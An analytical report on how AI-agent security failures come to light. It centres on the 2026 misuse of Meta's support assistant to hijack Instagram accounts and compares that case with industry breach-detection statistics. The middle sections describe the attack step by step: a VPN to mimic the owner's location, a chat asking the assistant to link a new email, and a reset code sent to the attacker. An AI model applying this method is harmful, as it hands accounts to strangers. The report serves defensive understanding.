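# How security failures of AI agents are discovered: prominent victims, ordinary victims and monitoring

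## What counts as discovering an agent security failure?

An AI agent is an AI system that can produce text and also take actions through connected tools, such as changing an account. Companies use agents in customer support and other routine work, and some can reset a password, move money or edit a record before any employee has looked at the request. A thief who can get such an agent to act doesn't need to break into the company's computers. *Agent misuse* means getting a deployed agent to use its permissions for someone who has no right to the result. The *operator* is the organisation that deploys the agent and controls its permissions and logs.

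In spring 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant, and much of the news coverage led with the Obama White House account. The episode suggested the hypothesis that such failures are discovered only when they affect somebody well known. Whether this is true depends partly on what counts as discovery. A customer may notice that an account is lost, an engineer may find the fault, and a newspaper reader may learn of the incident, perhaps weeks apart.

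### From a message to a changed record

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked industry and researchers for advice on agent security. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools to take a range of discretionary actions. NIST limited the request to systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and excluded chatbots that are not set up to act autonomously.

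In a hypothetical example, an energy supplier uses a support agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that they have changed banks, gives the new account number and asks for the refund to go there. The scaffolding software passes the message to the model, together with the supplier's instructions and a list of available tools. The model can only produce text, so it writes a tool call containing the name of the tool that updates bank details, the customer number and the new account number. The scaffolding software then sends the change to the customer database under the agent's own login. That login has permission to edit bank details, so the database overwrites the old number, and the refund goes out overnight.

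No step in this sequence verifies that the person typing is the customer, so the supplier has to add a check. It can write ordinary code that blocks the change until the person enters a passcode sent to the phone number on file. It can also instruct the model to confirm who is asking, but this is weaker because a persuasive message may lead the model to ignore the instruction. Without a working check, a stranger who knows the customer number gets the refund, and the log records a valid change by an authorised login.

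An incident can count as agent misuse, as defined above, even if the stranger's message is simple and the model is not at fault. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the request in the Instagram case was too plain to count as a proper injection attack (a message crafted to override the model's instructions). Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, blamed a bug in a separate code path and maintained that the support tool itself had "worked properly". The case still fits the definition because the agent used its permissions for someone with no right to the result, wherever the missing check should have been.

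News reports often group agent security failures with two other kinds of failure. In the first, a criminal uses an AI agent to attack somebody else. NIST explicitly excluded such cyberattacks from its request. The distinction can be hard to draw. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident-response business, describes a password-stealing program that ran prompts through an AI tool already installed on the victim's machine to search for access tokens. The attacker used the victim's agent, but only after getting into the machine by other means. In the second kind, there is no attacker, as when an agent misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong records. NIST lists harm from "uncompromised models" as a separate risk.

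Agents run by criminals and agents that make mistakes without an attacker's involvement are included here only for comparison, because their failures are discovered differently. A criminal who runs an agent also controls its logs. When an agent makes a mistake on its own, nobody is trying to hide the result, and the person who gave the instruction may be watching. Published categories do not always separate mistakes from attacks. OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues software risks, includes "tool misuse and exploitation" in its list for agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that this entry covers ambiguous prompts and excessive privileges as well as poisoned inputs, so an incident filed there may not have involved an attacker.

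### The confused deputy

The basic weakness is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the billing records. A customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler then overwrote the billing records, using a permission that the customer did not have.

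Hardy traced the trouble to "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler used the customer's authority to write debugging output and its own authority to write statistics, but it had no way to indicate to the operating system which one applied. No single line of code was obviously at fault, since the code for debugging output had been correct until Tymshare widened the compiler's permissions. A list of forbidden file names would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there might be legitimate. Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with "capabilities", tokens that identify one file and carry the permission to write to it. A customer could then give the compiler only permissions the customer already held.

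A *confused deputy* is a trusted program that someone induces to use its authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. The refund agent is an example because the stranger cannot edit the bank details but can get the agent to do it, and the database checks only the agent's login.

Language models make this weakness harder to remove. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls them "inherently confusable". A model receives the operator's instructions and the stranger's message as one run of text, with no firm boundary between them, and predicts what comes next. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only make an attack less likely and less damaging, and that they should plan for an attacker who can do everything the agent's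 tools allow. One of the article's recommendations is that an agent processing someone's text should have no more privileges than the person who supplied it.

If some misuse will get through, somebody has to notice it. When the compiler was misused, Tymshare lost its own bills, so it had reason to notice. When the refund agent is misused, the customer loses money while the energy supplier's records appear to be in order, so the supplier may not notice.

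### Five moments

Reports often use the word "discovered" for several different events that happen between the first theft and the first news story. A possible timeline for the energy supplier follows.

| Moment | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| First misuse | 1 March | A stranger gets the agent to redirect one customer's refund |
| First signal | 4 March | The customer complains; support staff blame the bank and close the complaint |
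| Recognition of a common cause | 29 March | An engineer compares 60 complaints and finds that the agent changed the bank details in every one |
| Containment | 30 March | The supplier switches off the tool that edits bank details |
| Public disclosure | 20 April | The supplier announces what happened |

The first signal is the earliest trace that somebody could have acted on, whether or not anybody did. It may be a complaint, an alarm or an odd log entry. Recognition is different because it requires someone to see that separate losses have one source.

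The same events can give five different figures for how long detection took, depending on where the count starts and ends. The supplier could say three days, counting from the first misuse to the first complaint. Counting from the first misuse to the engineer's finding gives 28 days. The customer who complained on 4 March might prefer to count from the complaint to the finding, which gives 25 days in which the warning went unused. The supplier could truthfully stress in a press release that it closed the hole within a day of recognising it. The public, counting from the first theft to the announcement, would get 50 days.

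The standard reporting schemes settle only some of this ambiguity. VERIS, a vocabulary for recording security incidents developed by the telecoms company Verizon, has five milestones. VERIS's *Response* measures "time to discovery" from the initial compromise, meaning the first harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of some information, to when the organisation first learned of the incident. A separate milestone marks the attacker's first malicious action, which can come earlier. This milestone is useful for agents because David C expects attackers to need several tries before an attack works, so failed tool calls could give a first signal before the first successful misuse. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published a common format for incident reports in April 2025. The format has fields for the times of occurrence,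 detection, resolution and closure, but none for a warning received before detection.

Public registers can give even less detail. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) include an entry from Meta on the Instagram takeovers, which states that the breach occurred on 17 April, that Meta discovered it on 31 May and that it notified users on 19 June. Discovery therefore took 44 days, but the dates cannot show how many of those days passed without any warning rather than with complaints that nobody had connected.

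European law has a similar gap in its definitions. A company's deadline for notifying the regulator runs from when it becomes "aware" of a breach. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), a company that receives a tip from an individual, a news organisation or another source may investigate for a short period, during which it does not yet count as aware. This is reasonable because many tips are wrong, but it means the legal date of awareness can be later than the first signal.

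*Dwell time* is the time from the start of a compromise to its detection. Security firms use it as a main measure, and Mandiant puts the median for the intrusions it investigated in 2025 at 14 days. The measure was developed around break-ins in which an intruder enters a network and stays there, but agent misuse may consist of one short conversation per victim, with no intruder inside. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to NIST's request that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. For dwell time, the most informative adaptation to agent misuse measures from the first misuse to the recognition of a common cause, because until then the operator can repair single accounts but does not know what to switch off.

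Even that version can mislead if an analyst averages it over victims. Suppose 50 of the supplier's 60 customers lost their refunds between 23 and 28 March, after instructions for the trick had spread online. Each of those 50 waited six days or less for the engineer's finding, so the median wait was also six days or less, even though the fault had been open to thieves for 28 days.

### Who noticed, and who was harmed

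The *detection source* is whoever first recognised the failure: the operator, an outside party, the attacker or a victim. Attackers are included because some announce what they have done. STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information, covers this in its *DiscoveryMethodVocab 2.0*, with "public brag" and "private blackmail" as examples. Mandiant sorts its cases into internal detection, notification by an external entity and notification by the adversary, so victims have no category of their own. The FSB divides detection more finely, into ten external methods and six internal ones. The external methods include reports from customers, the police, competitors and unrelated parties such as bug hunters.

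Under VERIS, analysts choose the primary or first means of discovery. For the energy supplier, that could be the customer who complained on 4 March or the engineer who compared the complaints on 29 March. The customer noticed a missing refund but had no way of knowing about the agent, so strictly the operator is the detection source. However, the engineer would have had nothing to compare without the customers' complaints. A fair account of such a case has to record both who first reported a problem and who understood it.

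These lists also don't distinguish famous customers from ordinary ones, which is the detail that matters most for the hypothesis about fame. The FSB's format singles out "vulnerable customers" among the people an incident may affect, but it has no entry for celebrities or well-known brands. Aggregate figures on detection sources therefore cannot show whether well-known people reported the incidents, so the evidence has to come from individual cases.

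A *prominent victim* has a large audience, a public office, a major brand, or a direct line to the press or the operator. An *ordinary victim* has none of these and depends on normal support channels. Among the Instagram victims, the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force were prominent. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* shows the ordinary victim's position through complaints from people with stolen accounts that they had no way to reach a human. CPO Magazine quotes one user who had spent six hours trying.

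A failure counts as discovered through a prominent victim only if that victim's loss led someone to recognise the fault. Even when a famous person is among the victims, the operator may already have known about the fault, or an outsider may have spotted the method before anyone famous lost an account.

Some victims are hard to classify as either prominent or ordinary. NDTV's *Hackers Trick Meta's AI To Infiltrate Instagram Accounts* names the security researcher Jane Manchun Wong, who had also worked at Meta, among those affected. A researcher with a following and former colleagues at the operator is prominent under the definition. But if such a person reports a failure, it may come to light because they can diagnose the fault, which an actor with ten million followers couldn't do. Such cases are therefore weak evidence that fame alone leads to discovery.

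The Obama White House account raises a different difficulty. Inside Retail's *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta's AI weakness* describes it as dormant, so the people responsible for it may seldom log in. The account still counts as prominent because it has an audience. But if anyone notices a strange post there quickly, it is likely to be a follower, so the detection source would be an outside party.

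Owners of very short usernames are harder to classify as prominent or ordinary victims. Krebs on Security (2026) reports the hackers' claim that the names they had seized would resell for more than half a million dollars. A valuable name attracts thieves, but it doesn't give its owner an audience or a contact at the operator. Owners are therefore ordinary victims unless they have one of those for another reason.

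## How did the misuse of Meta's AI support assistant come to light?

Meta launched its AI support assistant across Facebook and Instagram in March 2026 and announced it in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026). On 31 May, the company disabled the feature that helped people regain access to locked Instagram accounts, because thieves had been using it to take over other people's accounts. Meta later described the failure in letters to US state officials, but most of the evidence about the feature's final days comes from the press. 404 Media and TechCrunch broke the story, and The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* relays TechCrunch's reporting on what happened afterwards.

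| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March | Meta rolls out the assistant and starts offering login help to some users in the US and Canada | Meta |
| 17 April | The breach begins, according to Meta's filing | Office of the Maine Attorney General |
| 30–31 May | Instructions spread on Telegram, and hackers deface the Obama White House and Space Force accounts | Krebs on Security |
| 31 May | Meta discovers the flaw and disables the recovery tool | Meta |
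| 1 June | 404 Media publishes the first report, and a Meta spokesperson announces a fix | The Next Web |
| 2 June | More users report losing their accounts | The Next Web |
| 5 June | Meta writes to state attorneys general | Meta |
| 19 June | Meta's date for formally notifying users | Office of the Maine Attorney General |

### The missing check

Meta advertised the assistant as a way to resolve account problems "from start to finish". According to the launch post, it could take actions such as resetting passwords on Facebook, and would be able to do so on Instagram "in the future". However, Meta had already begun offering login help on both services, and the thieves exploited a tool for this kind of account recovery. In its letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta calls the tool "High Touch Support" and says it let locked-out users request a password reset link by email.

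Pro-Iranian hackers posted a video of the method on Telegram, and Krebs on Security describes it. The attacker first used a VPN to make their internet traffic appear to come from near the account owner's home town. The attacker then requested a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link the target account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker could use the code to set a new password.

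The one-time code proved only that the attacker could read mail at the address it was sent to. This would have helped to show that they owned the account if the address had already been on file, but the attacker had supplied it a moment earlier.

According to Meta, the system should have compared the email address a user gave with the one registered to the account and rejected the request if they differed. Meta said a bug in a separate code path kept this comparison from working properly, so the system sent reset links to addresses the owner had never registered. If the comparison worked, people who had lost access to their old email address would need another way to prove their identity.

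Meta's statement that the support tool itself "worked properly" may therefore be accurate in a narrow sense, if another component was responsible for the check. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift was harsher in Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*. He called the case a "foundational architecture failure" because the model could take privileged actions without matching access controls. In both accounts, the fault lay outside the model's conversation with the attacker. A model better at detecting lies might have stopped some thefts, but making the missing comparison would have stopped this method altogether.

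It is less clear that human staff would have done better. The Next Web argues that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity before changing an email address, but Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers can also talk human support staff into giving them access. The assistant clearly did reduce the effort involved. Thieves of short usernames had previously relied on methods such as phishing, breaking into email accounts or bribing telecoms employees to redirect a victim's phone number, whereas with the assistant they could take an account in minutes.

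Meta had other defences. In a post about the assistant quoted by MacRumors (2026), Meta promised that its systems recognised a user's usual device and "familiar locations better than ever". The attackers used the VPN to counter the location check. Meta also asked some users for a selfie, but MacRumors reports that attackers got past this with AI. The March launch post described a separate AI system that had prevented an account takeover by noticing a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. An attacker who appears to be in the owner's home town avoids the first of those signs. It is unclear whether that system covered resets made through the assistant, or why the logs triggered no alarm for weeks.

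### How many accounts, and since when?

Meta's filing with Maine lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in the state. That is an average of about 460 accounts a day over the 44 days between 17 April and 31 May.

The total is an upper bound, as Meta explained in its letter to Nebraska, where it counted 37 users. Meta included users if somebody had reset their password through the support tool, they did not have two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone) switched on, and an unauthorised person had "likely" accessed the account. Meta added that some of the people who got into these accounts may have been the rightful owners. This is plausible because an owner who has lost access to an old email address has a good reason to give the tool a new one. In Meta's logs, that owner could look much like a thief, and Meta couldn't fully separate the two groups.

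SecurityWeek noted that the real number of compromised accounts could be smaller than 20,225, but Muncaster (2026), in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*, wrote that all 20,225 users' accounts had been compromised. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security) reported that Meta had notified "at least" that many people.

Reports also differ on where these people live. Claim Depot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) places all of them in the United States, but the figure on Maine's form is the total number of persons affected. Maine and Nebraska together have about 1% of the US population, so if all 20,225 people lived in the United States, roughly 200 should be in those two states, but Meta reported 67. That suggests the total includes users in other countries, although figures from two small states are weak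 evidence.

The average of 460 takeovers a day probably hides a sharp rise at the end, since MacRumors reports that takeovers "ramped up" once the method became public. Meta has given no daily figures in its letter or the Maine filing, so the earlier rate is unknown. If half the takeovers happened on the last weekend of May, thieves took about 240 accounts a day during the previous six weeks, and Meta missed a large and steady number of thefts. If nine in ten happened that weekend, the earlier rate was nearer 50 a day, and Meta missed far fewer thefts before reacting quickly when the number jumped.

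Reports also disagree about the starting date. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites 404 Media as reporting that Telegram users had been discussing the vulnerability since March, and MacRumors repeats this. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, gives the period as "several months", also based on Telegram messages that 404 Media had reviewed. Counting back from 1 June, that could mean February, before the wide rollout, but the phrase is too vague to support such an early date. Information Age, by contrast, puts the start of the Telegram discussion in late May, and Krebs on Security dates its spread across several channels to 31 May.

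These accounts can all be roughly right if a small group knew the method in March and a much larger one learned it in late May. Thieves who profit from a secret flaw have little reason to share it, and MacRumors quotes a researcher as saying that Telegram channels selling black-market Instagram services had made a lot of money from the assistant. However, every report that gives the March date relies on 404 Media's reading of the messages, so the evidence for it is weaker than the number of reports suggests. If thieves were already using the method in March, the flaw went undetected for at least 61 days rather than 44. People may also have discussed the method in March without anyone using it successfully until 17 April, or Meta's investigation may have been unable to trace the misuse any further back.

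### The last weekend of May

For most of this period, the thieves had reason to keep quiet, because short usernames sell to collectors and a seller does better if Instagram doesn't notice the theft. But the pro-Iranian hackers wanted an audience, and they put political images and messages on the accounts of the Obama White House and John Bentivegna, the Chief Master Sergeant of the Space Force. According to Krebs on Security, the Telegram account that posted the instructional video also linked to screenshots of the defaced accounts. The defacements and the publicity for the method therefore came at least partly from the same people.

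Other thefts came to light around the same time. The retailer Sephora and the developer Albert Renshaw, who owned the username @albert, also lost control of their accounts. Reuters describes a "wave of complaints" on X and Reddit from users who could no longer get into their accounts.

Some account owners may have had an earlier hint, because the method began with an ordinary password reset request, which can send an email to the real owner. The security researcher Jane Manchun Wong reported receiving several such requests. One reader commented under the Krebs article that Instagram had sent them a few emails the week before, apologising for trouble logging in, and that they had responded by adding a second login factor. The comment is unverified, and people receive unwanted reset emails for many reasons, so it is weak evidence of an attack. It does show how easily an owner can deal with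 such a warning without Meta learning anything from it.

Even an expert victim could struggle to work out what was happening. Tangermann quotes a post in which Wong, unable to log in, wondered whether Meta's new account centre was "glitching out" or somebody was attempting a hack. Wong could see that the password had changed, but could not tell from that alone that the support assistant was responsible.

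### Did the fix work?

According to Meta's letter, the company disabled the recovery tool on the day it identified the misuse, removed the faulty code path from live systems and cancelled every outstanding reset link that the path had generated. It also made affected users pass a security check before they could log in again. It had not yet repaired the comparison of email addresses, but promised to do so before relaunching the tool. On 1 June, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone announced that the issue had been resolved.

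Users continued to report takeovers the next day. According to Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, Wong's main account had its password changed again, and Wong lost a secondary account with a four-letter name. Esther Crawford, a director of product management at Meta, reported losing a five-letter username. Members of a Telegram channel called Bugify Vault claimed that Meta had only removed the "Get Support" button from the app. If so, the fix was superficial, because anyone who knew the format of the request the button sent to Meta's server could send the same request from a script. Two days after Stone's announcement, Hutchinson (2026), in *Hackers continue to exploit Meta’s AI agents*, still treated the exploit as possibly active.

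The hackers' claim contradicts Meta's letter, and neither side has published evidence that settles the matter. Some of the later reports may not reflect new thefts. Stone warned that people might receive password reset notifications or have to answer security questions as Meta secured their accounts. An owner could mistake these measures for another attack, though Crawford, who worked at Meta, was presumably better able than most users to tell a company reset from a theft. Thieves could also have kept selling usernames they took before 31 May, so later sales don't prove that the thefts continued. Meta says it contained the misuse on 31 May, but the real date could be a few days later.

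In the first days of June, Instagram told some affected users that it had "detected some suspicious activity" and that they should reset their passwords. Meta's filing with Maine dates the formal notice to users to 19 June, so someone who lost an account on 17 April would have waited nine weeks for it. Stone declined to tell TechCrunch how many accounts the hackers had compromised, and the public learned the number only from the state filings, which US notification laws require.

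### Which accounts did the flaw expose?

Meta maintains that an attacker with a new password still could not enter an account protected by two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers also said their method failed against every account with a second login factor. Engadget explains that attackers could request a reset on such accounts but not complete the takeover. The agreement between Meta and the hackers is fairly strong evidence, because Meta had reason to play down the flaw, while hackers showing off a method had reason to exaggerate its reach.

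Two reports suggest that two-factor authentication did not always stop the hackers. Tangermann writes that the new email address allowed them to complete it, but may be confusing the second login factor with the one-time code in the reset process, which went to the attacker's own address. Wong's claim is harder to dismiss, since the four-letter account reportedly had two-factor authentication switched on. The hackers may have used another route into that account, or a variant of the method that worked after Meta's first changes. If a variant did defeat two-factor authentication, Meta's total would not be an upper bound, because it left out every account with that protection.

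A second dispute matters more for the hypothesis about fame. The Next Web reports that Meta confirmed the hack of the Obama White House account but denied that the hackers had used the support assistant. The hackers' screenshots of the defaced page show that they got into the account, but not how. If Meta is right, the best-known victim was not a victim of agent misuse, though Sephora and Bentivegna would remain as prominent examples. Even then, the hack could have contributed to the discovery, because the public defacement might have prompted Meta to examine recent takeovers and find the flaw behind the others.

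### What alerted Meta?

Hackers publicised the method and took over prominent accounts, and Meta discovered the flaw, all within about two days. Neither the Maine filing nor the letter to Nebraska identifies what alerted the company, though the timing suggests that it was the prominent takeovers. Meta writes that it "discovered" the vulnerability, which could mean that an internal alarm went off or that an employee read a message from somebody outside.

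The public instructions are at least as likely as the famous victims to have brought the misuse to light. 404 Media reports that Telegram groups for security researchers, as well as hacking groups, had been sharing videos and screenshots for several days. Any of those researchers could have contacted Meta. The video was also more useful for finding the fault than a defaced account would have been, because an engineer could try the same steps on a test account and see the reset code arrive at the wrong address. A strange post on a celebrity's page shows only that somebody got in, perhaps with a stolen password.

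The rise in takeovers after the method became public might also have been enough to alert Meta, since a jump in resets to unfamiliar addresses could have triggered an alarm even if every victim had been obscure. Ordinary users were also complaining on X and Reddit that weekend. A reporter's question is another possible source. 404 Media published its report the day after Meta's discovery, and reporters usually ask a company for comment before they publish, though there is no public evidence that a reporter contacted Meta before it discovered the misuse.

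These explanations are hard to separate because the pro-Iranian hackers helped to cause several of the events at nearly the same time. By posting the video and advertising the defacements, they gave Meta famous victims, a demonstration of the method and probably a surge of new thefts. Krebs on Security places the defacements after the instructions began to circulate, but the dates are not precise enough to show whether the defacements or the instructions reached the right person at Meta. An internal record of the hour of the first report and who sent it would settle the question.

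The period before that weekend is more informative. If the filing is correct, thieves misused the tool for six weeks without Meta shutting it down, and the victims' losses in that time did not lead the company to the flaw. 404 Media reported that users with stolen accounts complained they had no way to escalate the problem to a human, whereas Wong told Reuters that reinstating an account took about 5 to 10 minutes. The contrast suggests that some people could get help much faster than others, but it doesn't show that Wong's case led Meta to the flaw.

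Staff cuts may have contributed to the delay. Hutchinson relays reports that Meta had nobody available to review the problem as it arose, and Android Authority mentions unconfirmed reports that layoffs and transfers had shrunk Instagram's trust and safety division by 60%. Neither account shows that a complaint about the assistant went unanswered for lack of staff. Meta did have a more general warning about AI agents. Tangermann recounts a March report in The Information that an in-house agent had caused a serious security incident by exposing user data to people without authorisation. That incident involved a different system, so it doesn't show that anybody at Meta knew about the flaw in account recovery.

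Lawsuits could bring better evidence. In June, ClassActionU, a website that recruits plaintiffs for class actions, was inviting affected users to come forward. If a case got far enough that the parties had to exchange documents, lawyers could ask for support tickets, bug reports and internal messages from April and May. They could match the tickets against Meta's list of 20,225 users and see how many had complained before 31 May. A cluster of early complaints would mean that Meta had enough information to spot the misuse for weeks but failed to connect the cases. If there were almost none, it would be more likely that the victims had not noticed their losses, had found no way to report them, or had mostly lost their accounts on the final weekend.

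## How are security breaches in general discovered, and how long does it take?

According to Meta's dates, thieves misused its support assistant for 44 days before the company discovered the flaw. To judge whether that is slow, the closest comparison we have is the security industry's annual reports on data breaches. Mandiant, IBM and Verizon publish three of the best known. These mostly cover break-ins to company networks, and two of their headline figures for detection time differ by a factor of 13. Much of that difference comes from how each publisher collects its cases.

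### How the publishers collect their cases

Mandiant counts the attacks that its own consultants investigated. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers more than 500,000 hours of this work in 2025, across more than 16 industries. Technology companies made up 17% of the cases and financial firms 14.6%. Investigators with access to a client's systems can often work out from logs and leftover files when an intruder got in. But the data only include companies that hired Mandiant, so they presumably miss those that dealt with a small incident themselves or couldn't afford outside investigators.

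The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out a study of breaches that IBM sponsors and analyses. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026). FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* reports that Ponemon interviewed more than 3,500 security and business leaders, or about six per organisation. Interviews can cover breaches that no outside investigator saw, but the accuracy of the dates depends on the interviewees' memory and records.

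IBM also counts more kinds of event than Mandiant, which looks only at targeted attacks. *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (Underhill, 2026) attributes 55% of the breaches to malicious attacks, 23% to human error and 22% to IT failures. IBM's figures can therefore include a customer database that an employee left open to the internet, even if no criminal ever found it.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) has the widest range of contributors of the three sources. It covers the twelve months to October 2025 and combines the company's own cases with incidents from police forces, forensic firms, law firms, insurers and industry groups. Its headline findings are about how attackers get in and what they do afterwards, rather than who notices them, but they help show how typical the other two samples are.

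The three publishers differ widely in how many of their cases involve ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Verizon finds it in 48% of breaches. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary of the IBM study, reports that 39% of IBM's organisations had a ransomware incident. For Mandiant, the share is 13% of investigations, according to CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026). The publishers don't define the category identically, but a gap this wide suggests that they are looking at quite different sets of breaches. This affects the figures on discovery, because ransomware criminals have to announce themselves to get paid.

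### Who notices first

Mandiant found that the affected company was the first to detect evidence of malicious activity in 52% of its 2025 cases. An outsider told the company in 34% of cases, and the attacker did in the other 14%. The table compares these figures with the previous year's and shows ransomware separately. The column for other attacks is calculated from Mandiant's overall and ransomware figures and the 13% ransomware share. The 2024 figure for attackers is calculated by subtracting the other two from 100%.

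| Who noticed or gave notice first | All cases, 2024 | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware, 2025 | Other attacks, 2025 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 43% | 52% | 41% | 54% |
| An outsider | 43% | 34% | 15% | 37% |
| The attacker | 14% | 14% | 44% | 10% |

The share of breaches that companies discovered themselves rose by nine percentage points in a year, and the share discovered by outsiders fell by the same amount. The share revealed by the attackers stayed at 14%. Ransomware accounts for only about six of those 14 points, so attackers also announced themselves in roughly a tenth of the cases without ransomware. In many of these, criminals probably stole data and threatened to publish it without locking any files, since CSO Online reports that extortion featured in 23% of Mandiant's investigations.

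The last column is the closest comparison for the Instagram case, because there is no sign that the hackers demanded a ransom or contacted Meta directly.

The 52% figure depends on the mix of attacks. If ransomware made up 48% of Mandiant's cases, as it does of Verizon's, and each type of attack were still discovered in the same way, the share of cases revealed by the attackers themselves would rise from 14% to about 26%. Companies would have noticed first in about 48% of cases, and outsiders in 26%. We can reasonably conclude from Mandiant's data that companies find about half of serious intrusions themselves, but the data aren't precise enough to distinguish 52% from 45%.

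Companies also seem to find intrusions sooner than outsiders do. CSO Online reports a median dwell time of nine days when companies detected the intrusion themselves and 25 days when an outsider told them. These figures fit Mandiant's overall median of 14 days.

This comparison doesn't show that better monitoring would save a company 16 days, because the two groups contain different intrusions. An intrusion that sets off an alarm on the third day is found before any outsider has had much chance to notice it. Outsiders are left with the intrusions that the company's monitoring has missed, which are likely to be harder to spot. Better alarms might even raise the outsiders' median by removing the easy cases from that group, although nobody would have found any intrusion later than before.

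Underhill reports IBM's findings that internal teams identified and contained breaches about 15% faster than external providers, and that companies making extensive use of AI and automation in security did so 65 days sooner than companies that used neither. But companies may bring in external providers for their most difficult breaches, and the heavy users of AI and automation probably have larger security budgets. The teams and tools may explain part of both differences, but the averages don't show how much.

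### Why 14 days and 183 days can both be right

Half of the intrusions Mandiant investigated were discovered within 14 days, the median. Organisations in IBM's study took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, 247 in total, according to SecureWorld. Mandiant's median should be compared with the 183 days, because containment begins after discovery.

Part of the difference is arithmetic. A median is the middle value when the cases are in order, whereas a mean divides the total by the number of cases, so a few very long ones can pull it up. Suppose that nine companies took the following numbers of days to detect a breach:

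2, 5, 8, 11, **14**, 90, 250, 500, 767

The median is the fifth value, 14 days. The total is 1,647 days, so the mean is 183. Both figures are accurate, but none of the nine companies took close to 183 days. If the slowest company had taken another 900 days, the mean would have risen to 283 and the median would still have been 14.

Real detection times have this kind of long tail. Mandiant reports a median of 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get hired for remote jobs under false identities. Intrusions that used a hidden access program called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average.

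However, the long tail can't be the whole explanation, because the typical breach in IBM's study was slow too. IBM's cost figures make it possible to estimate the median. Breaches that took less than 200 days to identify and contain cost an average of $4.32 million, those that took longer cost $5.65 million, and the average for all of them was $4.99 million. If *s* is the share of breaches that took more than 200 days, then:

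5.65*s* + 4.32(1 − *s*) = 4.99

This gives *s* ≈ 0.50, so about half of the breaches lasted more than 200 days. The median time to identify and contain a breach was therefore around 200 days, compared with a mean of 247. Even if a typical company spent 64 of those days on containment, it took more than four months to identify the breach. Using medians for both studies would narrow the gap, but most of it would remain.

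The remaining gap must come from what the two studies count and how they count it. Mandiant measures dwell time only for attacks, whereas 45% of IBM's breaches began with an error or an IT failure. A database exposed by mistake can go unnoticed for a long time because no intruder sets off an alarm and no criminal sends a demand.

Accidents alone probably don't explain the difference between IBM's and Mandiant's figures. If the malicious attacks in IBM's study had taken 60 days to identify on average, already well above Mandiant's median, the other breaches would have needed to average 333 days to produce the overall mean of 183. It is more likely that the attacks IBM studied also took longer to identify than Mandiant's.

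Mandiant and IBM may also end their counts at different points. Mandiant stops when a company first detects evidence of malicious activity, such as a single suspicious login. The executives IBM interviews may take "identified" to mean the day the company confirmed that customer data had leaked. For the imaginary energy supplier whose agent redirected refunds, the count would be three days if it ended at the first complaint and 28 if it ended at the engineer's finding. This difference could easily add weeks to IBM's figure, although nobody can tell how many from the published averages.

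### How detection times have changed

Mandiant's median time to discovery was 146 days in 2015, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). It had fallen to 16 days by 2022, which Reed (2023) described as the shortest on record at the time, and it reached 10 days in 2023. It then rose to 11 days in 2024 and 14 in 2025.

IBM's figures have improved much less. PYMNTS's *IBM Finds Improper Controls in 97% of AI-Related Data Breaches* gives a mean of 241 days to identify and contain a breach in the 2025 study, the lowest in nine years. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that the mean rose to 247 days in 2026, the first increase after five years of improvement. The two trends are compatible because a mean falls slowly when companies get better at catching ordinary attacks but still miss a small number of very long ones.

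Better monitoring is an obvious explanation for the fall in Mandiant's median dwell time, and Reed relays the view that companies also benefited from sharing information with each other. Attackers' behaviour also matters. Spies try to stay hidden for as long as possible, while extortionists deliberately end the dwell time by sending a demand. If extortion makes up a larger share of attacks than it did in 2015, the median would have fallen somewhat even if companies' defences had not improved.

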